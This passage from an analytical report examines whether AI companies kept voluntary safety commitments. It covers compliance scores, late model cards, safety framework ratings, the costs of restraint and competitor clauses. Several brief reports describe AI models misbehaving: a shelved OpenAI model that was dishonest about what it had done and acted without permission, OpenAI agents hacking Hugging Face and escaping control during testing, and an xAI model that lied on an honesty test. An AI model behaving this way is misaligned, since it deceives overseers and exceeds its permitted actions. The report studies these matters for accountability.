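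On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple did worst with 13%.

One indicator concerns trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The signatories promised to empower these teams, but the commitments don't define "empower." Wang and colleagues passed a company only if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams with the power to block malicious users.

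OpenAI got a zero on this indicator, while Inflection, which met only 37% of the indicators overall, got a point. A zero means that the researchers found no company document that met their conditions, so OpenAI's team wasn't necessarily weaker than Inflection's. OpenAI may have given its team too little power, or it may have had a strong team that it never described in enough detail.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish information about their conduct, so a company that published nothing broke that promise, at least for models within the commitments' scope. Two of OpenAI's five zeros were for public reporting. Wang and colleagues found that it had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or the uses for which the model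 was suitable. Silence also suggests that a company failed to keep its promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts few reports. Eight companies got no points for that commitment.

The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. The zeros are weak evidence of poor security, because companies have good reason to hide their security measures from potential thieves and some of the eleven mostly don't develop models. But each of the three practices was documented by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without putting their weights at risk.

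The scoring is also too generous in places. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but half of the sixteen signatories made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information about risks there. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway.

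The scores are weak evidence of whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because there are no comparable scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show what they did differently because of their commitments.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Apple joined in July 2024 and had only five months, which may partly explain its low score.

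Inflection's score supports that explanation. Inflection signed on the same day as the other six companies in the first group, but it was the only one of the seven outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. The other six averaged 74%, while Inflection scored 37%, below the average of the companies that joined in September. One company isn't enough to be sure, but the kind of company that signed seems to matter more than the date it signed.

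The two groups also made slightly different promises. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model, so a September signatory couldn't exempt a new flagship model on the grounds that a competitor had a better one. The July signatories scored higher despite their looser wording, so the wording probably had little influence on how much companies disclosed.

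### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is much easier to check. When the summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the twenty signatories had published a finished framework, several of them in the final week.

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Finished framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
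| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Framework after the deadline | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No published framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Some companies met the Seoul deadline with no effort because they already had a framework. In a progress report before the summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the one it had published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise. Anthropic's first framework was older still. These two companies only had to keep an existing policy in place, whereas companies such as Amazon and Cohere had to write a new one.

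xAI's draft is harder to judge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that it contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Since the document was only a draft, xAI could argue that it had never been bound by those thresholds. But anyone who compared the two versions could see that the thresholds had disappeared soon after a model passed them.

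The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen signatories shortly after the deadline and found that most had not fully met the commitment. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework on time. Rivals could therefore conclude that Meta had kept its commitment or broken it, depending on whether they checked only that a framework existed or also what it contained.

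The six signatories without a framework still had none when Stelling and colleagues updated their study in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms this for Mistral and Z.ai as of 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. There is no public sign that any of the six has published one since.

Mistral may have a framework that the public has not seen. It signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. The regulator could then know how Mistral manages severe risks while Mistral's competitors do not, but supplying the framework to a regulator would still fall short of publishing it.

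### What the published frameworks promise

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, and reduces risk, as well as who inside the company is responsible.

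Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, if it could hardly be better. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower score than one that writes "we will". One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it will accept, such as a level of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from a biological weapon. No company reached 25% on defining such limits. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

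The overall score is the average of the four areas. Anthropic leads with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 has 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best-rated passage on every criterion from its competitors:

| Area | Median | Best company | Best passages combined |
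|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is the most useful. Every passage behind the 54% comes from a framework that some AI developer has already published, so the companies can't easily dismiss it as unrealistic. The comparison with nuclear power, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, may be unfair to a young industry. The gap is widest in governance, where only Anthropic had a position resembling an executive risk officer and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audits. Developers can appoint an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, but they might need one to decide how to measure the risk from a new kind of model, an area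 where even the best passages add up to only 39%.

A low score usually means that a company's promise was weak or vague, and is not evidence that the company broke it. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can carry on without breaking its word. Vague wording matters to the theory that defection spreads, because competitors can't observe a breach if they can't tell what would count as one. A vague framework protects a company from accusations of defecting but gives competitors less reason to trust that the company will hold back.

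The scores have several other limits. Stelling and colleagues read the frameworks at face value, so a company with strict rules that it ignores would score higher than one with good practices that it hasn't written down. They also checked whether a framework described a process but could not tell whether the process was any good, so a company could earn points for capability thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of much larger developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, but somebody without that connection still needs to confirm the result. Anthropic's scores apply to its May 2025 policy, not to the major revision of February 2026.

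Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues, who put Meta one point ahead, attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how disasters might happen and about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that let the company decide later.

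### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, assesses the widest range of company practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to whistleblowing. It also sent the companies 35 questions, but only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

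Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The scores below run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
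|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Only Meta improved. OpenAI lost a grade because its score fell by 0.03, too small a change to be meaningful. xAI's score fell much further, for several possible reasons. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. The institute had also added an indicator for safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexualised images of others, including minors. A second new indicator covered military work, and one expert joined the panel. The two editions are therefore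 not strictly comparable, and a lower score can reflect worse conduct, less disclosure or stricter criteria.

The index also does not directly measure whether companies keep their promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for instance, got low grades but had not signed the Seoul commitments, whereas Z.ai and Mistral had signed them. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies without a framework could still gain some credit for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". It is odd to reward a company for promising a framework that it has failed to publish. The reviewers also criticised four leading companies for rewriting their policies to weaken their pause commitments.

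Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute's views have also influenced what it measures. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

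A worried panel may well grade every company too harshly, but this should affect the grades more than the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in the index, the White House commitment scores and the framework scores, each of which used criteria chosen by a different team. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades, and all three assessments reward companies that publish a lot.

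Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, since a company that gives away its weights can't easily do that. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. Meta published one after years of releasing open models, and a framework could set out the division of responsibility that Mistral describes.

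The July 2026 edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's pause in August or anything else developers did in the second half of the year. The institute also says that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. For example, it had no way to check Anthropic's statement that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation.

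### Which breaches rivals can see

These assessments rely mostly on public evidence, so their blind spots are largely the same as a competitor's. How much a rival can find out differs from promise to promise:

| Promise | What public evidence can reveal | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and how its versions differ | Whether staff follow it |
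| Report on each major new model | Whether a report came out and what it covers | Which test results the company left out |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | Whether there is a scheme and what it pays for | What the company does with the reports |
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | Whether the marks are present and easy to remove | Very little |
| Protect model weights | Little, until somebody announces a theft | Who has access and how the company watches them |
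| Pause above a risk threshold | Announced pauses and delayed releases | The test results and any work that continued |

By a rough count, 12 of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used cover things outsiders can see for themselves: public reports, rewards for finding flaws, and marks on AI-generated content. The other 18 mostly cover conduct that outsiders learn about only if the company describes it.

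A developer's competitors are the companies most likely to react if it defects, and they can sometimes see a defection that the public can't. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered. A journalist therefore couldn't tell whether one member was holding back. The other members would know what it had shared with them, but not whether it had found a flaw and kept it to itself.

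Insiders could expose many of the remaining breaches, but companies make this unnecessarily hard. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Companies volunteer some facts themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had used a model widely before outside testers finished their work. Anyone who checked only the release date would have seen that the tests came before the public launch, but would have missed this earlier internal use.

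Rivals can also mistake a company that keeps its commitments for a defector. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it looks the same from outside as one that doesn't protect them. As in the cartel model, competitors may then retaliate although nobody has cheated, in this case by cutting their own security spending. Companies with good security would prevent this by disclosing more about it.

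Most of the visible breaches also involve documents. When a report is missing, competitors can see that the company neglected its paperwork and may infer that it neglected the tests too. A company that ran poor tests but wrote them up neatly would escape notice. If developers copy what they can see, careless reporting should spread more easily than careless testing, and the assessments would show the decline in reporting but not any decline in testing.

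Auditors could close part of this gap if they have access to a company's systems and staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December 2026 that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The effect on rivals depends on who sees the results. If auditors report only to the company or the government, they may get a hidden breach corrected before any competitor hears of it. If they publish their findings, they will also reveal defectors that nobody had noticed, and competitors will learn at the same time whether those defectors faced any consequences.

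## What developers gained or lost by breaking or keeping a commitment

Rivals can easily see that a safety report is missing, but they must also think the breach benefited the company before they will copy it. A defector's success is weak evidence of that, because nearly all the leading AI companies grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, including those that kept their commitments. A company's gain from a breach is the difference between how it did and how it would have done if it had kept its commitment. Nobody has measured that difference for any AI developer, so the dates, sales, contracts and lawsuits in each case are only indirect evidence of its size.

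### Late and missing documents in 2025

| What the company owed | Due in 2025 | Somebody had noticed by | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March (release) | 2 April | Short card on 16 April, 22 days late |
| OpenAI: safety report for GPT-4.1 | 14 April (release) | 15 April | No system card |
| xAI: final safety framework | 10 May (its own date) | 14 May | Framework on 20 August, 102 days late |
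| xAI: model card for Grok 4 | 9 July (release) | 12 July | Card on 20 August, 42 days late |

Google had promised three times to report on its major models: at the White House, in the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, and in Seoul. It would have been hard for Google to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to be covered, because it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

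Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google called the March version a preview, so on this reading the full report was not yet due, although the public could already use the model. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found the card's safety information "meager".

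A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would stop companies from postponing reports by calling a release a preview. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

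There is no sign that the missing model card lost Google any customers. Google reported that its Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 650 million by October. Much of that growth came after Google launched a popular image-editing tool in August, and the missing model card probably did not attract any users.

OpenAI probably kept to the wording of the White House commitments, though it read them narrowly. The commitments covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But customers lacked information they could have used. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming and so profits from finding weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had published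 no report that customers could use to check this claim.

OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later. One customer who did react, the software developer Manton Reece (2025), called the missing report "a little concerning" on his blog but did not say he would stop using OpenAI's models.

xAI missed a deadline that it had set itself. The Midas Project pointed this out within days, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI does not seem to have explained the delay in public, and xAI (2025) finally issued the framework in August. In the meantime it had released Grok 4 without the public report that it had promised in Seoul, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The company did not answer questions about a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested Grok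 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was "no system card" and no information about dangerous capabilities, Futurism reported. Both were speaking for themselves, but their posts are unusually direct evidence that people at rival companies saw a breach. Neither suggested that their own employer should now publish less.

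Five days after xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts of the same size, so the missing card neither lost xAI the deal nor won it special treatment. In January 2026, xAI raised $20 billion from investors. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted the missing card and wrote that xAI's mistakes "do not build developer trust". But he was writing mainly about a scandal over antisemitic posts by the Grok chatbot, so any separate reaction to the missing card is hard to detect.

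xAI soon departed from its new framework too, this time over whether it should release a model at all. The framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, reports xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. She objects that a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, arguably makes loss of control more likely.

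Of the 2025 cases, this one looks most like a developer gaining from a breach. Grok Code Fast 1 quickly became the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. xAI was offering it for free through several coding tools at the time, which probably explains its popularity better than the missed threshold does. Still, xAI could not have released the model when it did if it had applied the threshold. It is unknown how long xAI would have needed to make the model honest enough to pass. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed narrowly with 49%.

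### A disputed safeguard in 2026

The best-documented departure from a safety commitment in 2026 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

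Within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading is also troubling because the company says it has no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, so the safeguards may never come into force.

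OpenAI kept GPT-5.3-Codex on sale. On 5 March, it released GPT-5.4, which had the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The work behind the disputed release thus reached OpenAI's flagship product within about a month. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so investors were not avoiding the company. But OpenAI has not disclosed how long adding the disputed safeguards would have taken, so it is unclear whether skipping them saved days or months.

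Google faced a similar accusation that month. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro, which would mean the public used that model before Google published its model card.

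xAI may have left out a model card again in 2026. xAI (2026) put a new safety framework into effect on 30 June, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the company released Grok 4.5 without a card nine days later. The article comes from a website that calls its reporters "minds" and may be written by machines, so it needs confirmation. It also contains a striking claim about money. The rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and Park reports that the combined AI business earned more than 95% of its revenue by renting out computing power, including about $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million from Google. If those figures are right, a missing model card could have had little effect on the company's revenue, and two of the rivals best placed to punish it depended on its computers.

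### The price of restraint

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it accepted the burden of the protections before it knew that its policy required them.

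The protections included more than 100 security controls and a set of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, an earlier version of the filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The version for Opus 4 may have added less computing. The filters made each answer more expensive, but the decision did not visibly delay the model. Investors put $13 billion into Anthropic that September, so they at least tolerated the safeguards, though nothing suggests that they invested because of them.

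Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI took a similar precaution. It applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, without definite evidence that the system had reached that level. OpenAI might have been more willing to accept the extra expense because a competitor already had. But both companies' models were also becoming more capable in biology, which could explain the two decisions just as well.

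A developer gives up more when it withholds a finished product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

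OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so it went without an improved model for roughly a month, perhaps slightly longer. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost sales. How much damage to its reputation it avoided is just as uncertain, since a deceptive model might have caused another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The decision also went beyond the Preparedness Framework, whose three areas of dangerous capability do not include honesty towards users. Rivals could therefore see that OpenAI had been cautious, but had no evidence that it was keeping a public commitment.

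Anthropic received the heaviest penalty in any of these cases after refusing to give way, though the dispute was not about a safety framework. It wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that pushes a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

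Anthropic's direct loss was modest for a company of its size. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1% of the nearly $20 billion a year in revenue that Gallagher reports it was earning in early 2026. Losing defence contractors as customers could add considerably to that. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. This showed other developers a competitor winning business that a stricter company had put at risk, although the example is complicated by OpenAI's statement that its agreement contained similar limits. Some consumers sided with Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. These events show that a customer as powerful as the US government can make restraint expensive, but they concern what buyers may do with a model, so they provide little evidence about what it costs to test one properly.

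### California's lawsuit

Weak safeguards can also lead to lawsuits. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that he wanted to force the company to change its business practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Bonta began investigating after the attack.

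California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading public statements that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and cites the company's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint's introduction does not mention the Preparedness Framework, the White House commitments or the Seoul commitments. The complaint therefore treats OpenAI's assurances as potentially misleading statements by a business and does not ask the court to enforce a joint pledge.

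Legal action over misleading safety statements might lead competitors to promise less instead of protecting more, because a company that never describes its safeguards gives a prosecutor fewer statements to call misleading. Staying silent would not protect them completely, because Bonta also argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a claim based on the danger itself rather than on a broken promise.

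OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026) and argued that it targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If that is true, competitors have reason to worry that they could be sued next. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's allegations, so any penalty is unknown, but OpenAI already has to pay lawyers and answer subpoenas. It was also defending itself in Florida, whose attorney general had accused it in June of concealing ChatGPT's risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

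### Did breaking a promise pay?

Releasing models without their safety documents probably saved developers very little time. Waiting for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would have delayed its release by at most 22 days, or about 9% of the nearly eight months before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that it had finished its safety tests before the release, so only the six-page card remained, and staff could have written it while the tests were running. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that companies which miss such basic commitments are "clearly releasing models too quickly" in a rush to dominate the field. Competition may well have made Google careless, but the card could also have been late because Google gave paperwork a low priority or preferred not to publish awkward results on launch day.

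Skipping a safeguard could save a developer much more than skipping a report. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 held up part of its training for two weeks, and shelving GPT-6.1 set it back by about a month. The releases of Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the breaches that could have brought a comparable gain, but both companies dispute that they broke their rules. Rivals might envy a company that skipped a safeguard, but they have to argue over whether it had committed to that safeguard. They can be certain when a report is missing, though they have little reason to envy the company for skipping it.

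There is no evidence that customers punished a defector. No published study has compared a developer's sales before and after it broke a safety commitment, or surveyed business customers about whether a missing system card changed what they bought. The complaints by Reece and Willison show only that some software developers read system cards. Claude's rise on the download chart suggests that consumers can react when a dispute makes national headlines, but late model cards rarely get that much coverage.

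Funding is no more informative. Investors gave billions to xAI after it missed its deadlines and to Anthropic after it adopted safeguards early. Every leading developer is receiving so much money that a small penalty for breaking promises, or a small reward for keeping them, would be impossible to see.

Staff have reacted more clearly in at least one case. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to press reports in May 2024, the team never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned that month, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to work for Anthropic. Losing a prominent researcher to a direct competitor was a real penalty for OpenAI, although his disagreements with the company went beyond this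 one unkept promise. There is no public record of comparable resignations over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.

OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late at the start of 2025, Google was late with a report in March, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. The sequence looks a little like contagion, though none of the companies is known to have pointed to another's omission, and OpenAI and Google gave quite different excuses. They could all see that a missing report led to critical articles and an open letter, but to no known loss of business. As with the financial restatements, a breach could then spread just because nobody punished the first offender.

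## Policy clauses that let a developer lower safeguards when a rival does

Some developers' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which typically lets the developer lower a safeguard once another company has an equally capable model without that safeguard. Using the clause neither breaks nor revises the developer's commitment, so a count of breaches and formal revisions would not include the lowered safeguard.

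*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025: the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, plus Shanghai AI Lab. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

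### How the clauses developed

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the clause to ordinary competition. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate, whereas the earlier clause had called for consulting the government before acting.

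OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no competitor clause. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer has a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
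- acknowledge the change publicly;
- stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it also requires that the rival's safeguards be weaker and that OpenAI's remain the stronger of the two.

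Another passage in OpenAI's framework has weaker requirements. When the company's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group looks at "any public evidence" of those companies' safeguards and does not have to confirm it rigorously. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a comparison that decided the outcome should still become public. But OpenAI would not have to say that it had lowered a safeguard, or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

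In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause under which its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that clause in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it protect a model's weights less strictly if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The announcement of the September version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) carries an update dated 17 April 2026.

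### Meta's test and moving baselines

Meta's framework, first published in February 2025, makes the comparison part of the threshold itself. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, meaning the scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

Read literally, the test could classify two models as non-critical even if either would be critical on its own. Suppose that Meta and a competitor each finish a model that could help terrorists make the same weapon. If only Meta's model existed, it would be critical. Once the competitor releases its model, the terrorists no longer need Meta's, so Meta's falls below the threshold. If the competitor applied the same test, its model would not be critical either, since Meta's could replace it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in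 practice.

A threshold based on what a model adds to existing tools moves whenever a rival releases something dangerous. Amazon uses this comparison in its thresholds for weapons and hacking, and Microsoft also considers it, counting models with public weights among the existing tools. By contrast, OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. With a fixed baseline, a rival's careless release cannot change whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, though it can affect the separate decision about how strong those safeguards should be.

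### The case for a clause

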